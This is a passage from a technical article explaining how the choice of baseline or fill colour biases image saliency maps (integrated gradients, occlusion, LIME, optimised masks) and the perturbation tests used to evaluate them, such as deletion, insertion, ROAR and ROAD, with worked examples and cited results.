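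They also ran a larger test on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced the most-credited pixels with either an average colour or blurred pixels and measured how quickly the correct class's score fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines, and the blurred baseline did about as well when the replacement was also a blur. When they instead removed a box around the centre of the credited area, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random credits. Objects are often near the middle of a photograph, so this second test is easy for any map. They did not name a best baseline.

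A more recent comparison supports this. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports DiffID scores for ordinary integrated gradients on ResNet-18 with 500 ImageNet photographs. DiffID combines deletion and insertion, and higher scores are better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, so changing only the baseline almost doubled the score. This does not prove that the blurred baseline explained the network most accurately, because deletion and insertion also depend on a choice of fill.

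Morasso and colleagues list earlier comparisons in brain imaging, geoscience and ImageNet classification in which different baselines also produced different maps. Black is still the usual choice, however. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, November 2026) describes a black baseline as standard practice and uses it on both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

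### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion covers one patch of the photograph at a time and measures how much the class score falls, without using a path between two images. Ancona and colleagues define a patch's credit as the score of the original photograph minus the score with that patch replaced by the fill.

Suppose a photograph has a class score of 8 and the content of one patch contributes 1 of it. If the contributions simply add up, three fills give three different credits:

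| Fill | Fill's own contribution | Score after covering | Credit for the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral for the class | 0 | 7 | +1 |
| Favours the class | +1.5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| Counts against the class | −1 | 6 | +2 |

A region's credit in a saliency map is its content's contribution to the class score minus the fill's contribution. When the fill contributes more than the content, the credit is negative, and the map would show useful evidence for the class as evidence against it.

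If a fill contributed the same amount everywhere, it would shift every credit by 1.5, making some signs wrong but preserving the ranking of the patches. A real fill's effect probably varies across the image, since a black patch barely shows against dark fur but has a sharp outline against a bright sky. Suppose covering the sky removes no evidence, but the outline lowers the class score by 1. The sky then gets a credit of +1 and ranks above the object patch, whose credit is −0.5.

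Published occlusion maps vary in ways that fit this account without confirming it. Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, and only the larger squares produced a map that centred on the main subject. They attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, since covering several features together can have a different effect from covering each one alone. Margeloiu and colleagues moved a patch 50 pixels wide across their skin photographs in steps of 25 pixels. For the ordinarily trained network, the maps showed noticeable importance for skin near the edge of the picture, far from the lesion. Neither experiment varied the patch's colour, so neither separates the effect of the fill from the effect of losing the covered content.

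### LIME with eight colours

LIME covers many regions at once, fits a weighted sum to the results, and uses each region's weight as its credit. If the regions' contributions are additive, this weight is again the contribution of the region's content minus that of the fill, so LIME would also give the patch in the earlier example −0.5.

The pattern of covered squares can also affect the scores. If a scattered arrangement makes "crossword puzzle" more likely and lowers the score for "dog", no single square causes the drop. A weighted sum has no term for the arrangement, so it may attribute part of the effect to individual squares, which is one way missingness bias can enter the map.

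To find out how much the colour matters, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan fills, the eight colours made by setting each of the red, green and blue channels to its lowest or highest value. Each map used 1,000 altered copies of a photograph. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the regions LIME credited most under each of the 28 pairs of colours. They scored the overlap as they had for lists of objects, dividing the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one.

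For ResNet-50, the maps agreed only slightly more than random ones. Two random lists of 20 squares out of 196 share about two squares on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. Lists that shared ten squares would have a similarity of 0.33. Changing the colour therefore replaced most of the regions that LIME had ranked as most important.

This is strong evidence that a single LIME map of ResNet-50 is unreliable, but the fills that people normally use may disagree less. Six of the eight colours are vivid, and the eight do not include middle grey, a common choice. LIME's random selection of regions may also cause some of the disagreement. Repeated runs with one colour and different random selections would measure this effect.

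With token dropping, the maps of the vision transformer ViT-S agreed perfectly because the method uses no colour. This agreement does not show that the maps are accurate.

### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of covering regions at random, a program can search for the smallest area whose removal lowers the class score. Fong and Vedaldi proposed this in 2017, and Jain and colleagues applied a version of it to ResNet-50. Their mask *m* is a grid of 14 by 14 values between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps a square of the photograph, 0 replaces it with black, and values in between blend the two. With fill *b*, and leaving out a small amount of added noise, the altered image is

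*m* × *x* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

The search is for the mask with the lowest total of three quantities: 0.01 times the amount deleted, a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring squares, and the model's output for the original class. The squares deleted by that mask are then considered important.

Nothing in this total requires the output to fall because the object has gone. A black shape that raises the score of some other class lowers the original class's probability as well. Suppose the photograph shows a dog, and ignore the penalty for abrupt changes:

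| Squares deleted | Cost of deletion | Remaining probability of "dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 over the dog's face | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10 in the background, forming a shape that suggests another class | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The search would select the background squares, and the map would show them as the network's evidence for a dog. The penalty for abrupt changes discourages scattered patterns, but a compact black shape could still have this effect.

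A fill that favours the class causes the opposite error. If black supports "dog", covering the face might leave a probability of 0.70. The penalty of 0.20 brings the total to 0.90, no better than deleting nothing, so the search may leave the face unmarked. Black regions of the photograph also tend to stay unmarked, because replacing black with black cannot change the output but still adds a penalty of 0.01 per square. Like integrated gradients, optimised masks therefore tend to miss evidence in the reference colour.

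Some searches, such as the one by Carter and colleagues, work in reverse and look for the fewest pixels that keep the class above a chosen probability. A fill that favours the class reduces the number of pixels needed. If the class already has a probability of 0.85 when the whole image is filled, and the threshold is 0.80, the search can meet the threshold without keeping any pixels.

Jain and colleagues tested their masks by blacking out the squares with the most credit. Predictions changed at about the same rate whether the squares were ranked by the optimised masks, by LIME or at random. They attribute this to missingness bias. Because the test also blacked out squares, it may not have distinguished good masks from bad ones, so the result does not show that the search exploited the black fill in the way described here. Repeating the search with several fill colours and comparing the masks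 would be a more direct check.

### Whether different maps can all be correct

Defenders of these methods reply that maps made with different baselines need not agree. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people assign blame to a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Ancona and colleagues similarly treat this kind of credit as a feature's effect relative to a baseline. On this view, both maps of the two-input model are exactly right. The map with the black baseline explains why the photograph scores higher than a black image, and the map with the white baseline explains why it scores higher than a white image.

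The reply is sound when the reader knows about the comparison and wants it. The tumour-free baseline in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* meets both conditions for a pathologist who wants a comparison with healthy tissue, and choosing different healthy slides might legitimately change the map.

A black baseline rarely matches the reader's question. A doctor looking at a dark lesion wants to know why the model chose melanoma over a harmless mole. The map only shows why the photograph gets a higher melanoma score than a black rectangle, and since both are dark, it doesn't credit the lesion's darkness. Even a correct calculation can therefore lead the doctor to conclude that the lesion's colour played no part. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) adds that a black image is usually an outlier for a trained model, which makes explanations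 relative to it seem irrelevant.

The usual way of drawing saliency maps makes it harder to tell what comparison they show. Sturmfels et al. and Margeloiu et al. both plot credits without their signs and cap the highest one per cent. Without signs, evidence against the class looks the same as evidence for it. If the program also scales each map to the same range of brightness, a total credit of 0.50 can look the same as a total of 0.85. A caption that names the baseline and gives the scores for both the image and the baseline would remove much of the ambiguity, as would separate colours for positive and negative credit.

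The reply has a further weakness for LIME. Integrated gradients accounts for the whole difference between two scores, apart from a small numerical error, but LIME only finds the best-fitting weighted sum, which may fit poorly when the regions' effects aren't additive. Each of the eight maps might still fairly describe the effect of covering ResNet-50's input with its fill colour. But a researcher who wants to know which parts of the photograph the network used needs an answer that doesn't depend on whether the fill was cyan or yellow.

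### Credit on the background of traffic signs

When a saliency map highlights the background, people often take this as a sign that the classifier has learned something spurious. Fills can produce this highlighting artificially, but it can also reflect a real but harmless use of the background. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs.

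They made six collections, each with 500 training and 600 test images per sign. In three, every sign stood in its typical environment, so a warning about wildlife appeared in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the surroundings were random. Within each group, the collections differed in how much the camera angle varied. They trained a ResNet-50 and two sizes of the newer ConvNeXt on each collection.

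They computed saliency maps with Kernel SHAP, which resembles LIME but weights the altered copies according to a rule from game theory. It divided each image into 49 squares and replaced hidden ones with zeros. The researchers then calculated how much of the positive credit fell on the sign. These are the results for images taken from the front, with all networks tested on signs in their typical surroundings:

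| Network | Credit on sign, random training backgrounds | Credit on sign, typical training backgrounds | Accuracy, random training backgrounds | Accuracy, typical training backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 65.9% | 63.3% | 99.88% | 99.89% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.7% | 61.9% | 99.85% | 99.86% |
| ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 73.1% | 99.81% | 99.83% |

Networks trained with typical backgrounds gave slightly more credit to the background and were also slightly more accurate. The gain in accuracy was consistent across camera angles and repeated training runs, but it was only 0.01 percentage points, or about five of the 49,200 test images. The extra reliance on the background also reduced accuracy when the background was misleading. On random backgrounds, ConvNeXt-Small scored 99.80 per cent after training with typical backgrounds and 99.83 per cent after training with random ones. Whether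 background credit is a problem therefore depends on where people will use the classifier.

A network may also need the background to see a sign's shape. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share of credit on the sign rose by 2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, generally a larger change than linking signs to their surroundings produced. They suggest that a network has to compare a sign with its background to tell a circle from a triangle, which is unnecessary when all signs have the same shape. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, which may account for part of the change.

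The researchers did not vary the fill in Kernel SHAP, so the zeros could have influenced the amount of background credit. They repeated the comparison with Grad-CAM, which needs no fill because it uses the responses and sensitivities of a late layer. Training on typical backgrounds was associated with more background credit in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM, so the fill is unlikely to explain the general trend. The two methods agreed much less on the amounts. For networks trained on random backgrounds and front views, the share of credit on the sign was 91.9 per cent with Grad-CAM and 74.2 per cent with Kernel SHAP for ResNet-50, and 54.7 and 65.9 per cent respectively for ConvNeXt-Small. A rule that rejected any classifier with more than, say, 40 per cent of its credit on the background would therefore reject ConvNeXt-Small under Grad-CAM but accept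 it under Kernel SHAP.

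## How the fill changes the result of a perturbation test

Perturbation tests also replace parts of the photograph with a fill, so a colour that distorts a saliency map can distort the map's score too. In some widely used versions of the test, random maps have scored about as well as maps computed from the network.

### Curves, areas and removal orders

A deletion test produces a curve of the model's output for the original class against the share of the photograph that the tester has replaced. Testers usually summarise the curve by the area under it, which is its average height. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, use this formula:

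deletion score = (1/*L*) × Σ *F*(*x*ₖ), summed over *k* = 1, 2, …, *L*

*F* is the class score, *x*ₖ is the photograph after the tester has replaced the *k* pixels that the map credits most, and *L* is the largest number of pixels replaced. A low test score means a good map. Gevaert and colleagues stopped at 15 per cent of the pixels, because the image resembles the training photographs less and less as the fill spreads. Other testers continue until they have replaced every pixel.

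Replacing the most-credited pixels first is called MoRF, for "most relevant first". LeRF, for "least relevant first", starts with the least-credited pixels, and the output should stay high for as long as possible if the map is good. With the same fill, a complete LeRF test produces the same images as an insertion test that restores the most-credited pixels first. In an image of 100 pixels, for example, replacing the 70 least-credited pixels with the fill gives the same image as restoring the 30 most-credited pixels to an image made entirely of the fill.

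### How a change of colour can reverse a ranking

Suppose a photograph of a dog has three regions. The face contributes 4 to the class score for "dog", the body contributes 2 and the sky contributes nothing, for a total of 6. Map A correctly ranks the regions face, body, sky. Map B ranks them sky, face, body.

Grey fill has no effect of its own in this example. Black fill resembles the dog's dark fur, so painting the face or the body black lowers the score by only 1 each. A black shape against the bright sky counts against "dog" and lowers the score by 4. A deletion test in MoRF order gives these class scores:

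| Regions replaced | Map A, grey | Map B, grey | Map A, black | Map B, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.67 | 2.67 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Map A ranks first when the fill is grey and second when it is black. The usual check on a fill is to classify an image made only of that fill. This check would not reveal the problem, because the all-grey and all-black images both score 0 for "dog". The ranking changes because the effect of black on the score depends on which region it covers. A fill that added the same amount to the score in every region would shift both maps' results equally and leave their order unchanged.

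Reversing the removal order doesn't reveal the error either. When the least relevant regions are removed first (LeRF), a higher score is better. Map A scores 3.33 with a grey fill and 1.00 with black, while map B scores 1.33 with grey and 3.00 with black. If the effects of the regions are additive, both orders always rank the maps the same way, even when that ranking is wrong.

### Random maps that score as well as real ones

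Jain and colleagues used a simple version of deletion called the top-K ablation test, in which the tester removes the *K* most-credited squares and checks whether the predicted class changes. They ranked the squares for each network in four ways: by the network's own LIME map, by that of a second network with the same design but different random starting weights, by that of the other type of network, and at random.

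On ResNet-50 with black squares, all four rankings changed the predictions at roughly the same rate. On ViT-S with dropped tokens, ViT-S's own map changed them fastest, followed by the map from its twin. ResNet-50's map and the random ranking changed few predictions.

Jain and colleagues again attribute the result for ResNet-50 to missingness bias. Poor maps could also have contributed, since LIME computed them with the same fill. The low score of ResNet-50's map on ViT-S is consistent with a poor map, but the two networks may also rely on different regions. When the researchers repeated the test on networks trained with half the squares missing, ResNet-50's own map did best. That training changed both the maps and the network's response to the test, so the repeated test does not show which of them caused the earlier result.

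Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, found a similar problem with the full deletion test. They computed maps for a ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Besides their own method, they tested five earlier ones and two maps that ignore the photograph: random values for every pixel, and a round blob in the centre. The last column subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score:

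| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel sensitivity × pixel value | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| iGOS++ | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's masks | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Phang and colleagues' masks | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Central blob | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

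The random map beat two of the five earlier methods on deletion. It also matched or beat all four versions of Gupta and colleagues' own method, which scored between 0.45 and 0.50. They conclude that deletion is not very informative for this kind of data.

The class probability averaged 0.66 after deleting a central blob and 0.45 after deleting random pixels, even though objects are usually near the middle of a photograph and deleting the blob should therefore remove more useful content. Scattered fill seems to have done more damage than losing the centre in one piece, much as scattered black squares did more harm than plain backgrounds in earlier experiments.

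This puts a compact map at a disadvantage on deletion, but it has an advantage on insertion, where it restores a connected piece of the photograph. The DiffID score subtracts one score from the other, which cancels much of this effect. The blob came close to the best maps on insertion, but its difference is only 0.08. DiffID cannot correct every error. In the dog example, it would still rank map B higher with black fill, because map B scores better in both orders.

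### Separating lost content from damage by the fill

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to calculate how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the fill. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet's validation photographs, replacing pixels with blurred ones. The blur was strong enough that accuracy fell to zero when it covered the whole photograph.

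Their method compares a photograph's own saliency map with one borrowed from another photograph, which they also shifted by 10 to 100 pixels horizontally and vertically. These invented figures show how it works:

| Map used | Accuracy lost, MoRF | Accuracy lost, LeRF |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own | 12 points | 2 points |
| Borrowed and shifted | 8 points | 7 points |

A borrowed map is unrelated to the photograph, so both orders should remove about the same amount of useful content. The extra point lost in MoRF order must then come from the pattern of blurred pixels. With the photograph's own map, the total loss in LeRF order is 2 points, so the fill caused at most 2 points of loss in that order. If the pattern does one point more damage in MoRF order, as it did with the borrowed map, the fill accounts for at most 3 of the 12 points lost in that order, and the removed content accounts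 for at least 9.

Brocki and Chung applied this calculation to four methods that use the network's sensitivity to each pixel. After the correction, all four still beat a random ranking when Brocki and Chung blurred up to 20 or 40 per cent of the pixels. SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their maps, did best at 20 per cent. At 40 per cent, the results for SmoothGrad and a variant that squares the sensitivities before averaging were too close to show which was better.

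So perturbation tests on ResNet-50 can distinguish real maps from random ones, at least with this fill. The calculation assumes that a pattern does the same damage on average when applied to another photograph. This assumption may fail for maps that follow an object closely, because a blurred patch hardly changes a clear sky but removes the texture of fur. The researchers also used only one fill, so the four methods might rank differently with black or grey.

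### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in 2018. It works as follows:

1. The tester uses the original network to compute a saliency map for each photograph.
2. The tester replaces the most-credited pixels, say 10 per cent of them, with the average colour of the dataset.
3. The tester trains a new network from random starting weights on the altered photographs.
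4. The tester measures the new network's accuracy on altered test photographs, then repeats the process with a larger share of pixels replaced.

The new network was trained on images containing the fill, so a fall in accuracy is less likely to come from unfamiliar colours or edges. Lower accuracy means a better map, because the pixels marked by the map were useful for recognising the class.

ROAR retrains the network after replacing pixels, so it doesn't test the network that the map was meant to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies mainly by the snow around them, and an accurate saliency map marks the snow. After the tester replaces the snow, the retrained network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves, and its accuracy may barely fall. ROAR would then score a correct map poorly. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. They argue that it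 measures which pixels are informative in the dataset, whereas most saliency methods try to show which pixels a particular model used.

They add that a retrained network may still use the fill, because the position and shape of the filled area may be informative.

### When the outline reveals the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem with information theory in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their central quantity is mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two classes are equally common, anything that fully reveals the class carries one bit of information about it.

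Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask showing which pixels the tester replaced, and *x*′ the altered image. A vertical bar means "given". Rong and colleagues derive this identity:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′)

The left side is the information the altered image contains about the class. It limits how accurate a retrained network can be, and so determines the result of ROAR. The terms on the right are the information the image adds when the mask is known, the information in the mask alone, and the information the mask adds when the image is known. ROAR is supposed to measure only the information that comes from the remaining pixels.

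They illustrate the problem with a task in which the class is "left" or "right", depending on where an object stands. An accurate map marks the object, so the tester paints over it. The remaining pixels reveal nothing about the class, but the position of the paint reveals it completely:

| Fill | Image adds to mask | Mask alone | Mask adds to image | Total in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable colour | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
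| Indistinguishable from the surroundings | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits |

If the fill has a recognisable colour, the retrained network can classify every image correctly from the fill, so ROAR gives an accurate map the worst possible score. If the network cannot detect where the fill is, its accuracy falls to chance, as it should when the map is accurate.

Rong and colleagues tested how much real masks reveal by training a ResNet-18 on only the masks made from saliency maps of CIFAR-10 photographs. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy with the most revealing maps, which combined integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on complete photographs. Another small network could tell almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with the dataset's average colour. A retrained network can therefore access nearly all the information in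 the mask.

This makes high accuracy after deletion very hard to interpret, although it does not prove that retrained networks rely on the mask, since the remaining pixels may contain much of the same information. The mask could also reveal the class without showing an object's outline. The original network's prediction influenced the saliency map, so the mask may encode that prediction in a pattern that means nothing to a person.

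A network that has never trained on masks can also give misleading results. Chefer and colleagues had found pixels that made a vision transformer predict randomly chosen classes, and Gupta and colleagues found similar pixels for a CIFAR-10 classifier. When Gupta and colleagues ran an insertion test on a photograph of a bird, using a mask designed to support "frog", the classifier assigned "frog" an average probability of about 0.71. They attribute this partly to the positions of the grey pixels.

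They therefore argue that a saliency method should score well for the predicted class and also fail to produce convincing maps for classes the model considers unlikely. In one example, the model gave a photograph probabilities of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". The method with the best insertion score for "desk", 0.70, also produced a map that scored 0.29 for "desktop computer", more than twice the model's probability. Another setting of the method scored 0.65 for "desk" and 0.15 for "desktop computer", so its maps followed the model's probabilities more closely.

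A method can pass this check without explaining the other classes. Phang and colleagues' method returns the same map for every class, so it seldom supports an unlikely class.

### ROAD and its less visible fill

To hide the outline, Rong and colleagues replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have brightnesses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the diagonal ones 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, the new pixel has a brightness of 1.6/6 + 1.6/12 = 0.4.

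Some of a missing pixel's neighbours may also be missing, so the program writes one equation for each missing pixel and solves them all together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise the replaced pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours. It became much harder, though not impossible, for the small detection network to tell replaced pixels from original ones.

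Rong and colleagues used this fill to compare eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10. They measured how well different versions of the test agreed, using rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings of the methods and 0 means no relation:

| Comparison | Average colour | Weighted neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
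| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad ranked worst in MoRF order and best in LeRF order among four variants of integrated gradients tested with retraining and the average colour as the fill. With the new fill, it ranked best in both orders. Its masks had revealed the most about the class, so one would expect this change if leakage had hidden the quality of its maps.

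With the new fill, retraining hardly changed the rankings, so Rong and colleagues recommend skipping it. They call this test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one saliency method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR. Unlike ROAR, ROAD tests the network that the map was meant to explain.

The higher agreement is good evidence that the average colour had distorted the earlier rankings, but it doesn't show that the new rankings are correct, because both orders can agree on the wrong map, as they do with black fill in the dog example. The fill also works less well in large gaps. Pixels far from the edge have only missing pixels as neighbours, so the equations produce a smooth blend of the colours around the edge. On a large photograph, the result may be a patch with almost no texture, which a network could still treat as evidence for some class.

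### Editing the photograph towards another class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, replaced the fill with realistic content. Earlier tests count any change of prediction as a success, even a change to "jigsaw puzzle". This test asks whether changing the marked region can turn the prediction into one particular plausible class:

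1. The tester finds the classifier's second choice for the photograph, such as "wolf" for a picture of a husky.
2. The tester marks the patches that the saliency map credits most, starting with 10 per cent of the image.
3. Stable Diffusion repaints those patches, using the name of the second class as its description.
4. If the classifier now predicts the second class, the map earns points. The number depends on whether a new saliency map for that class highlights the repainted area, or places that already supported the class.
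5. The tester repeats the process with larger areas, up to 50 per cent.

The researchers tested ResNet-50, VGG, a version of the older network AlexNet that separates cats from dogs, and the transformer ViT-B/16. For each test, they measured the average gap between real maps and a random one, after scaling the scores so that the worst map had 0 and the best had 1:

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT-B/16 |
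|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Generated content | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Generated content produced the largest gap for all three convolutional networks, although its advantage over blur on ResNet-50 was small. On ViT-B/16, its gap was about the same as those for blur and the average colour. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that replaced pixels disturb vision transformers less than convolutional networks.

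A large gap does not prove that a test is accurate, however. A random map marks patches all over the photograph, and an image generator may struggle to draw a wolf in them even if they were important to the classifier. A compact map gives the generator room to draw a whole face. Cohen and colleagues report that the generator has trouble with distant single pixels, and that above 50 per cent it often produces the second class by adding another object. The prediction might therefore change because the generator has added new evidence, whether or not the original evidence was in the marked area.

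This possible preference for compact maps could affect SmoothGrad's ranking. On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad came first with all three older replacements, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad came first with generated content. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had benefited from its scattered maps, which spread unnatural pixels over the whole image. Brocki and Chung's correction should have removed much of that advantage, yet SmoothGrad still came first in their study. The results are compatible because SmoothGrad may only be the best of the four methods Brocki and Chung compared, which did not include Grad-CAM or FullGrad.

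Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between two maps in cases where the new test ranked one first and an older test ranked the other first. Across 656 answers, people strongly preferred the map that the new test ranked first. This shows that the new test's top-ranked maps look convincing, but it is weak evidence that they describe the network correctly.

The test is slow, and it works only for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably. The researchers kept 661 ImageNet classes for ResNet-50 and VGG and 704 for ViT-B/16.

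### Which comparisons survive a change of fill

Gevaert and colleagues measured directly how much scores change with the fill. They tested 14 saliency methods on 256 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, using the average colour, a blur and random noise. These are the rank correlations between the scores:

| Test, most relevant first | Colour and blur | Colour and noise | Blur and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
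| Deletion | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Insertion | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

When the fill was noise, it influenced the insertion test more than the deletion test. One likely reason is that insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill, while the deletion test replaced at most 15 per cent of the pixels.

Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different fills provide largely redundant information, and recommend choosing one that suits the data. But they calculated each correlation between fills across photographs for a single saliency method, then averaged over the methods. A high correlation means that a method does well on the same photographs with both fills, but the ranking of the methods may still differ between fills. If a change of fill lowered all of one method's scores by the same amount, the correlation would stay the same, but that method could drop from first place to last.

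Recent work often reports several tests side by side. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, for example, gives results for deletion, insertion, DiffID, ROAR and ROAD. It introduces a version of integrated gradients that adds the main structure of the photograph before the fine detail, and compares it with nine other methods. The paper's ROAD result is the LeRF score minus the MoRF score, so it has the same structure as DiffID but a different fill. Ranking the methods by each score on ImageNet gives these places for six of the ten:

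| Method | DiffID: ResNet-18, VGG16, Inception v3 | ROAD: ResNet-18, VGG16, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral integrated gradients | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 5, 3 |
| SAMP | 3, 5, 3 | 8, 10, 9 |
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 8, 6, 8 | 4, 4, 5 |
| Pixel sensitivity × pixel value | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 9, 10 |

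The top two methods kept their places on all three networks, and the simplest method stayed at or near the bottom. The middle of the ranking was much less stable. Over all ten methods, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.59 for ResNet-18, 0.79 for VGG16 and 0.66 for Inception v3.

SAMP fell furthest. It builds its maps by searching for pixels that have a large effect when inserted or removed. It starts its insertions from a blurred image, so it may have found pixels that work well with particular fills. On ResNet-18, it came fourth in ROAD's MoRF order but last in LeRF order, so most of the fall came from images in which only the pixels it credited most remained.

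The paper also reports tests that need no fill, such as checking whether the pixel given the most credit lies on the object. Spectral integrated gradients passed this test for 67 per cent of photographs on average, and blur integrated gradients for 65 per cent. These tests avoid missingness bias, but they assume that the network relies on the object. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow around them, an accurate map would give the most credit to the snow and fail the test.

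A ranking that stays the same when the fill changes may still depend on the baseline used to compute the maps. On ResNet-18, ordinary integrated gradients had a DiffID score of 0.159 with a baseline of zeros, while blur integrated gradients, which always starts from a blurred photograph, scored 0.312. But in the paper's comparison of baselines, a blurred baseline almost doubled the ordinary method's score, so most of the difference between the two methods could come from their starting images. First place also changed in that comparison when the baseline was the average colour, with guided integrated gradients scoring 0.332 and the spectral version 0.325.

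## Choosing a fill or baseline that carries less class evidence

Changing the baseline or fill can reverse a comparison between saliency methods, so researchers need a reason for the baseline or fill they choose. No uniform colour is likely to be neutral for every class, because a colour has only three values to adjust. Researchers have therefore tried replacing the missing pixels with something other than a uniform colour, making the network skip them, and changing how the network is trained. Each approach removes some unwanted evidence, but most have weaknesses.

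### Several colours instead of one

The simplest remedy is to repeat the explanation with several baseline colours and average the maps. In the earlier two-input model, a black baseline assigned all the attribution to the object, and a white one assigned it all to the surroundings. Averaging the two maps gives the object 0.25 and the surroundings 0.425, so both appear on the map.

With occlusion, averaging over several fills works when their errors have opposite signs. In the earlier example, a patch's content contributed 1 to the class score, and three fills gave the patch credits of 1, −0.5 and 2, which average to 0.83, close to the correct value. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the colours share. Scattered squares biased ResNet-50 in much the same way whatever their colour, so an average of eight LIME maps could still reflect the pattern of the squares.

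### Blurred photographs

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A blurred patch keeps the local colour and brightness, so it stands out less than a black or grey one. Jain and colleagues found that blurred squares biased ResNet-50 less than painted ones did, but some of the hidden content was still recognisable.

A blurred baseline misses different evidence than a black one does, because blurring barely changes a clear sky. If a network treats a large blue area as evidence for "aeroplane", the attribution map leaves that area out because the baseline contains the same blue. A high "aeroplane" score for the blurred copy would be a partial warning of this problem.

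Ordinary integrated gradients blends the blurred image with the sharp one. Blur integrated gradients instead reduces the blur step by step, so coarse shapes appear before fine detail, and adds up each pixel's sensitivity times its change at each step. But the starting image probably matters more than this path, since ordinary integrated gradients did almost as well on ResNet-18 when it also started from a blurred photograph.

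### Adding a distractor to the blur

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, combine blur with a second fill. Their method, SEAMS, from July 2026, searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve a model's output. It gives each pixel a mask value *M* between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible), and builds the test image from three versions of the same photograph:

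*M* × original + *D* × distractor + (1 − *M* − *D*) × blurred copy, where *D* is the smaller of 1 − *M* and α

The distractor is the photograph after strong random changes, such as rotation, swirling and recolouring. α limits how much of both the photograph and the distractor can appear. If α is 0.1, a fully hidden pixel is 10 per cent distractor and 90 per cent blur. The search adjusts the mask and α together to keep the output close to the original while making α small. It draws four new distractors at each of up to 2,000 steps, so the mask cannot depend on one chance arrangement in the fill.

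To see how much the result depends on the fill, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the masks for ten ImageNet photographs and replaced the hidden pixels with either grey or a plain blur. These are the probabilities that a small vision transformer gave the original class:

| Photographs | Grey | Blur |
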